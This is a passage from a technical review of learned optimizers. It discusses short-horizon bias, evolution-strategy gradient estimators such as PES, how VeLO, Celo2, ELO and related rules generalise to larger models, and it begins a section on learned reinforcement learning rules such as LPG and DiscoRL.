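The usual remedy was truncation, which divides the run into segments of $K$ steps and backpropagates only within each. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained on runs of 100 steps in segments of 20. They also treated the model's gradients as independent of $\phi$, which avoided computing second derivatives. Truncation limits the memory and the number of bracketed factors in the product, but training then credits each segment's updates only with gains that arrive before the segment ends.

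*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) shows that a rule judged on only the next few steps will lower the learning rate far too soon. The test problem is a valley with 1,000 dimensions, some steep and some nearly flat. Its minimum appears to jump randomly at each step, as it does when gradients come from small batches of data. This noise keeps the parameters bouncing in the steep directions, and lowering the learning rate reduces the bouncing and the loss at once. Progress along the flat directions, however, needs many large steps, and its benefit comes late.

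After 250 steps, a schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead reached an expected loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached by the best constant settings. A schedule optimised for the final loss reached 4.25.

Without noise, the bias disappears, and the short-sighted schedule is also the best long-run one. The same is true for plain SGD if the curvature and the noise are equal in all directions. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that large batches or good rescaling of the gradients might make short horizons safe, but they do not show that any existing method achieves this.

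The same pattern appeared when training a small digit-recognition network. At step 20,000, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a schedule fitted to a horizon of 100 steps than with one fitted to 20,000 steps. These experiments tuned only a learning rate and momentum, but a learned optimizer can encode a schedule even without an explicit learning rate. Some hand-crafted rules do this too. Adagrad, for example, shrinks its steps over time as its sum of squared gradients grows.

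Covering the whole run with short segments does not help. Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate for a small network over 10,000 steps, starting close to the best value. With short segments, the outer loop lowered the rate and made the results worse, because the sum of the segment gradients pointed away from the true meta-gradient. With segments of 1,000 steps or more, it moved the rate in the right direction. Long segments give more accurate gradients, but those gradients explode, a problem that short segments avoid.

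### Estimating the meta-gradient from losses alone

Evolution strategies (ES) avoid the product of brackets by never differentiating through training. They try slightly altered copies of the rule and compare the results:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon_i\,\big[L(\phi+\epsilon_i) - L(\phi-\epsilon_i)\big].$$

Here $L(\phi)$ is the outer loop's objective for a rule with meta-parameters $\phi$, and each $\epsilon_i$ is a random change to all of them, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The bracket measures how much worse training goes with the change than with its opposite. Multiplying by $\epsilon_i$ assigns that difference to the meta-parameters in proportion to how far each moved, and dividing by $2\sigma^2$ turns the result into a slope. Pairing each change with its opposite greatly reduces the noise.

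On average, the estimate equals the gradient of a blurred objective, in which each value of $L$ is replaced by an average over nearby rules, and this smooths out the cliffs. If the objective always lies between 0 and $M$, the slope of the blurred version in any direction is at most about $0.4M/\sigma$, however long the inner loop runs. The gradient computed by backpropagation has no such limit. Metz and colleagues combined the two methods, weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance. Early in meta-training, the variance of backpropagation was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of ES, but by the end it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher.

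The weakness of ES is the amount of compute it needs. When applied to full-length training, it must finish $2N$ complete runs before it can adjust the rule once. Moudgil and colleagues note that VeLO was trained this way, with runs of up to 200,000 steps. Applying ES to short segments would take much less compute but would bring back the short-horizon bias.

Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, removed this bias with a small change. In Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES), every altered copy of the rule keeps training its own model from one segment to the next, and the algorithm remembers the sum of all the changes that copy has received:

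$$\hat g_k = \frac{1}{2N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_k^{(i)}\,\big[L_k^{(i)+} - L_k^{(i)-}\big], \qquad \xi_k^{(i)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon_j^{(i)} .$$

For pair $i$, $L_k^{(i)+}$ is the loss, summed over segment $k$, of the model trained with the changes added, and $L_k^{(i)-}$ is the same sum for the model trained with them subtracted. $\xi_k^{(i)}$ is the accumulated change.

The changes are accumulated because earlier ones affect later losses. With two segments, the second loss depends on $\epsilon_2$, the change made in that segment, and also on $\epsilon_1$, the change made in the first, because the first segment determines where the second starts. Multiplying the second loss by $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$ accounts for both effects. Segment-by-segment ES multiplies it by $\epsilon_2$ alone and so misses the delayed effect of $\epsilon_1$, the kind of effect a good learning-rate schedule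 depends on.

Vicol and colleagues tested persistent evolution strategies (PES) on a learned optimizer that trained a small image classifier for 1,000 steps. They split each run into segments of four steps, so PES could adjust the update rule 250 times per run. PES reached a lower loss than ordinary evolution strategies applied to each segment separately, and its results were more consistent across random starting points.

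The PES estimate can become noisier as a run is cut into more segments, because the accumulated change keeps growing. In one measurement, the variance first fell and then rose in proportion to the number of segments. The estimate is also biased unless the rule stays fixed during the run. In practice, the outer loop changes $\phi$ after every segment, so each model's state partly reflects older versions of the rule. Taking small outer steps limits this bias.

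The methods compare as follows, where $S$ is the size of the model's state and $P$ the number of meta-parameters.

| Method | Inner steps per adjustment of the rule | Memory | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | $T$, forwards and backwards | $TS$ | explodes or vanishes |
| Truncated backpropagation | $K$, forwards and backwards | $KS$ | short-horizon bias |
| Full ES | $T$ for each altered copy | $S$ per copy | very slow |
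| Truncated ES | $K$ for each altered copy | $S$ per copy | short-horizon bias |
| PES | $K$ for each altered copy | $S + P$ per copy | noise over many segments |

Even with an unbiased estimator, an update rule learns only from the steps that its training runs reach. Moudgil and colleagues drew the length of each run from 100 to 2,000 steps, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so every run covers the first hundred steps but only 23 per cent get past step 1,000. Huang and colleagues argue that this wastes computation on early training, which the rule learns quickly. Their method, ELO, saves the state with the lowest loss from each run and starts 80 per cent of later runs from a saved state.

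Doing only this made meta-training unstable, because the rule was exposed to late training before it could handle early training. Huang and colleagues therefore have the learned optimizer first imitate an expert, either Adam or Muon. The meta-objective then shifts gradually from matching the expert's updates to lowering the task loss, and during this shift the models' parameters follow a blend of the two rules' updates. Matching the direction of the expert's updates mattered more than matching their length. Besides serving as the expert here, hand-crafted rules supply the learned optimizer's inputs and often run the outer loop.

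### Final loss or average loss

The average loss over a run gives the outer loop more information than the final loss, but the two can rank update rules differently. Suppose one rule brings the loss from 1 to 0.1 almost at once and keeps it there, while another stays at 1 for half the run and then drops to 0.001. The first rule has the lower average loss, about 0.1 against 0.5, but its final loss is a hundred times higher.

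Wichrowska and colleagues used the average of the logarithm of the loss as a compromise. In this example it is $-2.3$ for the first rule and $-3.5$ for the second, so it ranks the rules in the same order as the final loss while still using the loss at every step.

VeLO's outer loop minimised the final loss, and users must specify the length of training in advance. Celo2's outer loop minimised the average loss over the training run. Averaging counts the higher mid-run loss against a rule that keeps the learning rate high, even if this lowers the loss later, so it still slightly favours quick gains. This bias probably matters less in Celo2 because the user sets the learning-rate schedule.

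Meta-training also requires choosing which data to measure the loss on. Metz and colleagues meta-trained one optimizer on training loss and another on validation loss, which is measured on examples the model did not train on. The first reduced training loss faster than the hand-crafted rules but did poorly on test data. The second reached a lower test loss than its tuned competitors. Because ES and PES need only a score, they can even target accuracy, which has no useful gradient.

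### When meta-training pays for itself

Let $C$ be the cost of meta-training and $s$ the fraction of computation that the learned rule saves in each later training run. Runs that would have cost $R$ in total then save $sR$, so meta-training pays off once

$$R > \frac{C}{s}.$$

Moudgil and colleagues put VeLO's meta-training at 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning), about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. If VeLO cut the computation for each training run by 10 per cent, users would have to apply it to runs that would otherwise take 40,000 TPU-months in total, about a hundred times the computation used to train GPT-3, to save as much as meta-training used. Celo2's meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours, so with the same hypothetical saving, 45 GPU-hours of training would be enough.

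Those 4.5 hours cover one successful meta-training run, not the experiments that led to the recipe. Huang and colleagues report 6 hours and 25 minutes on one H100 GPU for their version of Celo2, and they tried nine values for each of two settings, mostly on a smaller design. Even a hundred such runs would take only about 640 GPU-hours, which a 10 per cent saving would recover over 6,400 GPU-hours of training. Meta-training at this scale takes so little compute that the break-even point depends almost entirely on $s$. If $s$ is zero or negative on the models people want to train, no amount of use recovers the compute used for meta-training.

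The saving can also be much larger than 10 per cent if the rule makes tuning unnecessary. VeLO sets its own step sizes, so someone who would otherwise train a model seven times to find a learning rate saves six of the seven runs. At that rate, VeLO would save as much compute as its own training used after about 4,700 TPU-months. Few people repeat their largest runs seven times, so this saving applies mostly to small models. It does not apply to Celo2, for which Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates and three strengths of weight decay on language models.

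### Memory and time per step

Adam stores three numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself and two running averages. Celo2 stores about five, because along with the parameter it keeps three averages of the gradient and one of its square. It also keeps row and column averages, but these add little memory. A 2,048 by 8,192 matrix has 16.8 million parameters and needs only about 31,000 of these extra numbers. In 32-bit precision, a model with 1.3 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes with Adam and 26 with Celo2. It would need more than 400 with the LSTM of Andrychowicz and colleagues.

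Running the small network adds little time to a training step when batches are large, because its computation stays fixed while the computation needed for the gradient grows with the batch. Wichrowska and colleagues found their optimizer much slower than Adam on small batches, but the gap shrank as batches grew. The 39-input network performs about 180 multiplications per parameter at each step. Computing the gradient of a language model takes roughly three per parameter for every token, and Moudgil and colleagues used batches of about a million tokens for their largest model. A version of Celo2 without orthogonalisation took the same time per step as Adam. The full version took about 1.3 times as long because of its Newton–Schulz steps, which Muon also uses.

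This overhead reduces the time saved. If each step takes $r$ times as long as with the old rule, and the new rule needs a fraction $q$ of the steps, then the fraction of time saved is $s = 1 - rq$. At $r = 1.3$, the new rule has to reach the same loss in 23 per cent fewer steps to take the same total time as the old one, and in 31 per cent fewer to save 10 per cent.

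## How far do learned optimizers carry beyond the tasks they were trained on?

A learned optimizer is useful only if it works on models unlike those it was trained on. A new model can be wider (more units per layer), be deeper (more layers), or need a longer training run. It can also have a different architecture, different data, or a different objective, as when an agent learns from reward. A learned optimizer may handle one of these changes and fail on another.

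The simplest case is a run longer than those used in meta-training. Some inputs of the 39-input network described above encode the step number $n$ as $\tanh(n/\tau - 1)$. If meta-training stops at step 1,000, the input with $\tau = 10{,}000$ only takes values between $-0.76$ and $-0.72$. At step 25,000 it is 0.91, and the network was never trained to respond to such a value. Adam avoids this problem because its formula hardly depends on the step number after the first few thousand steps.

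Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an optimizer on digit-recognition networks with one hidden layer of 20 units, for 100 steps, and then tested several changes one at a time. It still beat the hand-crafted rules on networks with 40 units, on networks with two hidden layers, and when run for 200 steps. It failed when they changed the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input, from the sigmoid to ReLU. The sigmoid squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, while ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

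"Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent" attributes its optimizer's failure after a switch from sigmoid to ReLU activations to different training dynamics. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds a quarter, so it shrinks gradients as they pass back through the network, while ReLU's slope is 0 or 1. An optimizer whose only input is the gradient could easily go wrong after such a change. New data caused less trouble in another experiment, where an optimizer meta-trained on some classes of small photographs worked nearly as well on classes left out of meta-training.

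### VeLO and its limits

If a learned update rule fails on an unfamiliar activation function, one remedy is to meta-train it on many activation functions and to vary the rest of the task as well. Google researchers generated tasks for VeLO by randomly choosing a type of model, a dataset, a loss and settings such as width. The models included image networks, Transformers, recurrent networks and other learned optimizers. The researchers also made other random changes, such as lowering the numerical precision. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips.

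The main test in *VeLO* used 83 small tasks, similar to those in meta-training but more conventional. It measured how many steps Adam with a tuned learning rate would need to match the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. Adam needed more steps on every task, over four times as many on about half, and over 16 times as many on 14 per cent. (Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small advantage in loss can correspond to many steps.) The paper also used a stronger baseline, NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, with the best of 1,000 settings for each task. One run of VeLO beat it on more than 85 per cent of the tasks.

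VeLO also did well on some models that meta-training had not included. It beat the optimizer usually used to train an object-detection network, and it did about as well as a tuned Adam on a 200-million-parameter model that plays 46 Atari games.

The same paper reports many failures, the most important of which involve large models. On vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, VeLO started to fall behind Adam at about 300 million parameters and did notably worse at 650 million. Few of the meta-training tasks used models with even 25 million. Many runs on a 100-million-parameter language model diverged until the developers added weight decay, which gave users a setting to tune again. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, VeLO was unstable even with weight decay. It also made less progress per training step than an untuned Adafactor, a relative of Adam, even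 though VeLO used batches four times as large.

VeLO's performance also worsened as runs approached 200,000 steps, the length of the longest runs in meta-training. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, VeLO did better in 46,000 steps than the tuned baseline did in 184,000. With 200,000 steps or more, VeLO did worse than the baseline and worse than it had in shorter runs.

VeLO was meta-trained only on runs that started from random weights, and when it took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss jumped at once. This is a serious limitation because so much training adapts existing models. In reinforcement learning, a simulated four-legged robot trained to walk using PPO earned considerably less reward with VeLO than with default Adam. When VeLO used gradients from evolution strategies instead, the robot learned only to stand still.

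### An independent test of VeLO

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark: classifying images, reconstructing medical scans, predicting clicks on advertisements and predicting properties of molecules. VeLO's developers had used an early version of this benchmark and found that VeLO matched or beat Adam, tuned over 20 trials, on five of six tasks. Rezk and colleagues compared VeLO with five hand-crafted rules at default settings.

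The benchmark sets a target for each task and scores each rule on how quickly it reaches the target. Scores range from 0, for a rule that never reaches a target within the limit, to 1, for a rule that is fastest on all four tasks. VeLO must be given the length of the run in advance, so Rezk and colleagues also tried it with this input set to 75 per cent of the available steps.

| Rule | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
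|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, 75 per cent | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Adam easily beat VeLO on training loss, which VeLO was meta-trained to reduce, but VeLO did best on validation targets. Rezk and colleagues suspect that several of these models overfit, meaning they start to memorise their training data, so a rule that reduces training loss less can produce a better model. If so, VeLO did best on validation partly because it reduced training loss less. Its slower steps may also have helped, since it took fewer of them in the same time. Each step took 39 per cent longer than with the reference rule on the advertising task and 18 per cent longer on images.

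Tuning would only have helped the hand-crafted rules, so the untuned baselines make VeLO's defeat on training loss more convincing and its lead on validation less so. The two studies' results also differ on individual tasks. In the developers' own test, the molecule task was the one where tuned Adam beat VeLO, but in the study by Rezk and colleagues, VeLO reached a lower training loss on that task than default Adam. With only four tasks, such differences in set-up matter a lot.

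Rezk and colleagues also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. VeLO reached the training target for advertising in time when the run length was set to 75 per cent of the full length, but not when it was set to the full length. For molecules, it reached the target with the full length but not with 75 per cent. Adam, the rule VeLO was meant to replace, also needs a run length for its learning-rate schedule, so VeLO is no worse in this respect.

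### Rescaling updates with width

VeLO's trouble with large models has a partly understood cause. Take a unit with $n$ inputs $x_i$, whose output before the activation function is $z = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Suppose the optimizer moves every weight by $\delta$ in the direction that raises $z$. Then

$$\Delta z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta\,|x_i| \approx n\,\delta\,\overline{|x|},$$

where $\overline{|x|}$ is the average size of an input. With $\delta = 0.001$ and inputs of about size one, the output moves by about 1 in a layer of width 1,024 and by about 8 at width 8,192. Random initial weights are less of a problem, because their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. Updates do not cancel in this way, because the gradient of each weight is proportional to its input.

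Thérien and colleagues corrected for this with the maximal update parametrization, or µP, which other researchers had worked out for SGD and Adam. For a weight matrix between two hidden layers, they divide the learned update by the number of inputs:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{1}{n}\,\lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}.$$

Biases and the first layer keep the original update because their number of inputs does not grow with the network's width. The network's output is divided by $n$, and its initial weights follow matching rules. Thérien and colleagues proved that their scheme meets the conditions of µP for the 39-input network and for VeLO's design, provided weights and inputs become aligned during training.

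Both designs were meta-trained with and without the rescaling. The meta-training tasks were 1,000-step runs of image classification with simple three-layer networks of width 128, 512 and 1,024. Without the rescaling, the 39-input rule diverged at widths above 2,048 on the dataset used in meta-training. On larger images it diverged at width 512, even though meta-training had included that width. With the rescaling, the loss kept falling smoothly as networks got wider.

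Thérien and colleagues ranked six optimizers by training loss after 5,000 steps on five tasks at the largest widths. The corrected 39-input rule had the best average rank, 1.6, followed by the corrected VeLO design at 2.0, Adam with µP at 2.6, AdamW at 3.8, and the uncorrected learned rules at 5.2 and 5.8. The tasks included a language model and a vision Transformer, neither of which was covered in meta-training.

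AdamW was at a disadvantage here because Thérien and colleagues tuned it only at width 1,024, where they tried more than 500 settings on each task. They acknowledge that retuning it at every width was not feasible. Adam with µP is a fairer comparison because its settings are designed to carry over to other widths. It still ranked behind both corrected rules, though ranks do not show by how much.

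The theory covers only width, but the correction also helped with deeper networks and longer training. Both corrected rules stably trained networks with 16 layers, although meta-training used only 3. Without the correction, the 39-input rule diverged at once on the simple network, and the VeLO design diverged on both kinds of Transformer. Thérien and colleagues also trained three networks for 25,000 steps, 25 times the meta-training horizon. The corrected rules kept lowering the loss throughout. The best uncorrected rule made no progress on one network, became unstable on another, and diverged after 8,000 steps on the third. Thérien and colleagues suspect that steadier activations explain both results.

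### Varied tasks and a hand-tuned step size

µP deals with one known cause of failure. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, wanted rules that also withstand changes nobody has analysed, without VeLO's computing budget. Their optimizer, Celo, relies on task augmentation, which VeLO had also used. For each training run they draw a random number $\tau$, divide the initial weights by it, and have the model use $\tau\theta$ wherever it would normally use $\theta$.

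At the start, the model computes the same thing as before, but its gradients with respect to $\theta$ are $\tau$ times as large, and any change to $\theta$ has $\tau$ times the effect. With $\tau = 10$, changing $\theta$ by 0.001 changes the weights the model uses by 0.01. Varying $\tau$ therefore turns a handful of tasks into a wide range of them, and the rule's usual step is far too big in some and far too small in others.

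Celo's meta-training had two stages. The first trained a small network to compute updates, and the second froze that network and trained an LSTM to set one step size for the whole model. The Celo paper reports that after 24 GPU-hours of meta-training, Celo beat VeLO and 15 hand-crafted rules on a diverse set of tasks it had not been trained on. But a year later, Moudgil and colleagues wrote in the paper on its successor, Celo2, that Celo fails on large-scale tasks because it learns the step-size schedule as well as the update.

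Celo2 therefore leaves the step size $\eta_t$ to the user and rescales the network's output $\Delta_t$ for each weight matrix:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\Delta_t}{\mathrm{rms}(\Delta_t)} .$$

Here rms is the root mean square over the matrix. If the network's outputs are a hundred times too large on an unfamiliar model, the step stays the same. The best peak value of $\eta_t$ was 0.000464 on a language model with 30 million parameters, 0.0002 at 124 million and 0.00002 at 1.3 billion. A learned step size would have had to reproduce this 23-fold drop after meta-training on networks about a million times smaller than the largest model.

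Moudgil and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time and measured the validation loss on the 30-million-parameter model. These tests used the version without orthogonalisation.

| Version of the rule | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Default | 3.812 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |
| Four units per layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
| Output normalised only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Output never normalised | 3.961 |
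| Learned magnitude as well as direction | 3.900 |
| Decay of 0.999 instead of 0.95 for the squared gradient | 3.893 |

Task augmentation mattered most by far. Normalisation helped only if it was in place during meta-training, so it changes what the network learns as well as limiting oversized steps.

The full Celo2 rule, meta-trained on 8-by-8-pixel images, trained the 1.3-billion-parameter language model stably and reached a lower loss than AdamW or VeLO. It also trained a vision Transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest meta-training run, and matched VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. VeLO's meta-training had included both ImageNet and vision Transformers, while Celo2's had included neither. On three Atari games with PPO, Celo2 did about as well as a tuned AdamW, while VeLO got stuck at much lower scores.

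Two details make the language result less remarkable than it sounds. Meta-training used only tiny images, but people chose the network size and decay rate by how well a language model trained, so language modeling did influence the recipe. The AdamW baseline also used a decay of 0.999 for its squared gradients, a setting that made Celo2's result about 0.08 worse in the table above. Moudgil and colleagues took AdamW's settings from earlier tuning work and tuned them further, so 0.999 may suit AdamW better than Celo2, but it could also account for part of the gap.

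### Hand-crafted rules as teachers

ELO, the method of Huang and colleagues, leaves the design of the optimizer alone and changes its meta-training. AdamW or Muon acts as a teacher, which the learned rule imitates at first. If the teacher proposes the parameters $\theta^{E}$ and the learned rule proposes $\theta^{O}$, the model moves to

$$\theta_{n+1} = (1-a)\,\theta^{E}_{n+1} + a\,\theta^{O}_{n+1} .$$

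The weight $a$ rises from 0 to 1 over meta-training. At the start the teacher does all the training, so the model's loss contains no information about the learned rule. The outer loop therefore minimises a second mixture,

$$(1-a)\Big[0.7\,(1-\cos\omega) + 0.3\,\big|\,\lVert\Delta^{E}\rVert - \lVert\Delta^{O}\rVert\,\big|\Big] + a\,L_\tau ,$$

where $\omega$ is the angle between the two proposed updates, $\Delta^{E}$ and $\Delta^{O}$, and $L_\tau$ is the loss on the task. *Towards Robust Unroll Generalization in Learned Optimizers* describes a closely related method, LoLO, which also combines imitation with a store of earlier training states in order to extend the horizon.

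The best teacher depends on the learned optimizer being trained. AdamW worked best for the 39-input network, which treats parameters almost independently and so cannot easily imitate Muon's orthogonalisation of whole matrices. Muon worked best for Celo2, which already includes that orthogonalisation.

When Huang and colleagues used the 39-input network to train a vision Transformer on ImageNet, validation accuracy rose from 32.1 per cent with ordinary meta-training to 75.2 with ELO. AdamW reached 74.0, and Celo2 with ELO reached 76.4. On ResNet-50, an older type of image network, Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW by only 0.3 points (76.1 against 75.8), and the 39-input network did worse than AdamW, at 74.1.

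To get these results, the learned rules needed stronger data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to discourage memorising. They did best with six random alterations per image, compared with four for AdamW. With four, the learned rules overfit, which is the opposite of what Rezk and colleagues suspected of VeLO. Someone who replaces AdamW with such a rule may also have to retune the data pipeline.

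On language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower validation loss than a tuned Muon. At 1.3 billion parameters, it still beat AdamW and ordinary Celo2 but lost to Muon. Some of the lead at the smaller sizes may come from Huang and colleagues choosing their settings on those same models. They picked the teachers by the loss on the 30-million-parameter model. They set how often training resumes from a saved state by the loss on the 124-million-parameter model, although a much lower value did better on their image-based test. They acknowledge that their rules carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-crafted ones, and suggest adding µP.

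### Choosing among old gradients

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, restrict the learned part in another way. Their optimizer stores the latest gradient, the average of the two before it, the average of the four before those, and so on. Six such slots cover 63 steps, and 17 cover 131,071. For each group of up to 256 parameters, a network with 37,389 weights reads summary statistics of the slots and decides how to mix them:

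$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - s\sum_h a_h S_h, \qquad a_h \ge 0, \quad \sum_h a_h = 1, \quad 0 < s < 2 .$$

$S_h$ is the average gradient in slot $h$. The update is always a blend of gradients the model has produced. The formula for $s$ also keeps $s$ within a factor of about 2.7 once meta-training is over, so the network mainly controls how far back the blended gradients go.

Choi and colleagues meta-trained their optimizer on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters, in runs of 160 steps, using less than one GPU-hour. They then used it to train BERT-Tiny, a two-layer language model, for 100,000 steps, 625 times as long as the meta-training runs. The validation loss was 3.463, against 3.810 for Adam. On a GPT-style model of similar size, the loss was 4.250 against 4.268. Averaged over nine graph tasks, such as sorting papers by topic from their citations, test accuracy was 76.5 per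 cent against 73.8.

In both language tests, however, Adam trained the embeddings and the output layer. When the learned rule updated everything, its loss was higher than Adam's on both BERT-Tiny (3.889 versus 3.815) and the GPT-style model (4.299 versus 4.268). Its advantage on BERT-Tiny also depended on very old gradients, because with only 63 steps of history the loss was 3.824. The long history uses more than eight times the memory of Adam's averages, and each step on the GPT-style model took 2.3 times as long.

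The baselines were also weak, because Choi and colleagues left every hand-crafted rule at one default setting to imitate use without tuning. SGD had a step size of 0.01, while $s$ can approach 2. Even untuned, SGD with momentum roughly matched the learned rule on a small vision Transformer. Its accuracy was 32.5 per cent against the learned rule's 31.1 at the point of lowest validation loss, and 31.2 against 31.7 at the end of training. The most notable result is that the learned rule stayed stable over such long runs, but it is still unknown whether it beats a tuned Adam.

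### How much does the learned part contribute?

Celo2 borrows much from Muon, so Moudgil and colleagues compared the two on the 124-million-parameter language model. They built a variant of Celo2 that differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalises a matrix from the learned network instead of one from momentum. Both multiply the normalised step by a constant 0.2 and use Adam for the remaining parameters.

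The variant reached a validation loss of 3.35588, and Muon reached 3.35636. The difference of 0.0005 is about a sixth of the improvement that Wen, Hall and colleagues required to keep a changed setting. Standard Celo2, which lacks the factor of 0.2, reached 3.36785, so adding that factor lowered the loss over twenty times as much as replacing momentum with a learned network.

Celo2 ties with Muon at one model size. Its loss was lower than Muon's for most of the run, even though its learned network had only ever trained image classifiers, but it stores about five numbers per parameter where Muon stores two. Orthogonalisation also limits what any learned network can add, because it makes all singular values roughly equal and so discards much of the network's output. ELO's lead over Muon at this size suggests that better meta-training can still improve results with the same design.

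### Did transfer improve because less was learned?

The progression from VeLO to Celo2 suggests that learned optimizers transfer better when less of the optimizer is learned. Celo2 drops the learned schedule and the learned magnitude, and it uses Adam for some parameters. Dropping the learned magnitude lowered the loss, as did adding orthogonalisation and Adam. On BERT-Tiny, however, mixing a learned rule with Adam seems to have mattered more than the size of the learned share. The learned rule of Choi and colleagues beat Adam on language only when Adam updated some of the parameters, but the opposite division, with the learned rule on the embeddings and output layer and Adam on everything else, did almost as well, at 3.484.

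Other evidence weighs against this explanation. A Celo2 network with four units per layer did much worse than one with eight. Task augmentation, the most valuable ingredient in the table, makes training more varied without removing anything from the learned part. ELO more than doubled the 39-input network's accuracy on the vision Transformer while keeping all of the network's outputs. With µP, the network still set the direction and magnitude, and one division was added.

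A direct comparison of VeLO and Celo2 cannot answer this question because they differ in their training tasks, meta-objective, architecture and horizon. Celo2 also had the advantage of a step-size search on every language model, while VeLO ran once with its own step sizes.

A narrower explanation fits more of these results, namely that learned optimizers carry over better when people set the quantities that change with model size. The best step size fell 23-fold between 30 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the effect of an update on a layer grows with the layer's width. Meta-training on tiny networks includes no examples of either at full scale, but a person can tune the step size and calculate the effect of width. The direction of the update may depend less on size, which would make it safer to learn on small models. Muon's win over ELO at 1.3 billion parameters is a reason to doubt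 this, because Huang and colleagues had tuned the step size and normalised the updates, so the learned network controlled little besides the direction.

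## Can reinforcement learning rules be discovered, and do they carry over to new environments?

A learned optimizer has to set how far each parameter moves, and this caused much of its trouble with larger models. A learned reinforcement learning rule can use Adam for that step. In research at Google DeepMind, a learned network replaced the formula that rules such as DQN use to compute their targets, and the optimizer stayed the same.

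### A rule learned in toy worlds

Earlier attempts to learn a reinforcement learning rule kept the hand-designed value function. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) left it out. In its method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs a policy and, for each state, a vector $y$ of 30 numbers that add up to one. People don't specify in advance what $y$ should predict.

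The update rule is an LSTM that reads 20 steps of experience backwards, so that later events can influence the targets for earlier steps. At each step it receives the reward, the discount factor, a marker for the end of an episode, the probability the policy gave to the chosen action, and $y$ for the current and the next state. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's parameters move in the direction

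$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D\big(y_\theta(s)\,\Vert\,\hat y\big)\big].$$

The update makes the chosen action more likely when $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The constant $\alpha_y$ sets the weight of the predictions. In advantage actor-critic (A2C), a hand-crafted relative of PPO, the advantage estimate takes the place of $\hat\pi$.

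Learning what to predict made meta-training difficult. Episodes in the toy worlds could last 2,000 steps, but the LSTM processed only 20 at a time, so a distant reward could influence an early action only through $y$. At the start, $y$ carries no useful information, and improving it has no effect on behaviour until the LSTM learns to use it when setting $\hat\pi$. Oh, Hessel and colleagues needed several penalties to keep meta-training stable. They also had to adapt the learning rate to each environment during meta-training, because a rate too high for one world and too low for another gave contradictory signals about how large $\hat\pi$ should be.

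They meta-trained LPG on 15 toy environments. In some, the agent collected objects on a grid, and in others its first action determined a reward at the end of the episode. Most of the agents were tables with one entry per state. LPG beat A2C on most of these environments and did much better than a variant that learned only $\hat\pi$ and used a standard value function. The learned predictions $y$ contained much of the information in a value function. A small network could recover the true values from $y$ almost as accurately as from a conventional value estimate. It could also use $y$ to recover values for lower discount factors, but the conventional estimate held too little information for this.

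With no further meta-training, LPG trained agents that beat human scores on 14 Atari games. It did worse than A2C overall, though better on *Tutankham*. It learned *Breakout* slowly and settled on a poor policy in *Yars' Revenge*. People also had to choose the learning rate for the new games, as they would with a hand-crafted rule. But the number of games with superhuman scores rose with the number of toy environments used in meta-training, so a larger and richer collection seemed worth trying.

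### How DiscoRL works

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents DiscoRL, a method for discovering reinforcement learning rules. In DiscoRL, the agent's network has five outputs.

| Output | What it predicts | What sets its target |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi(s)$ | probability of each action | the learned rule |
| $y(s)$ | no preset meaning | the learned rule |
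| $z(s,a)$ | no preset meaning, one vector per action | the learned rule |
| $q(s,a)$ | expected return after an action | a hand-crafted formula |
| $p(s,a)$ | the agent's own policy one step later | a hand-crafted formula |

The learned rule is a neural network called the meta-network. It starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Like LPG, it reads a short stretch of experience backwards. Its inputs are the agent's outputs at each step, the rewards and the ends of episodes, and from these it produces targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. A second recurrent component carries information from one update to the next throughout the agent's training. The agent then reduces the loss

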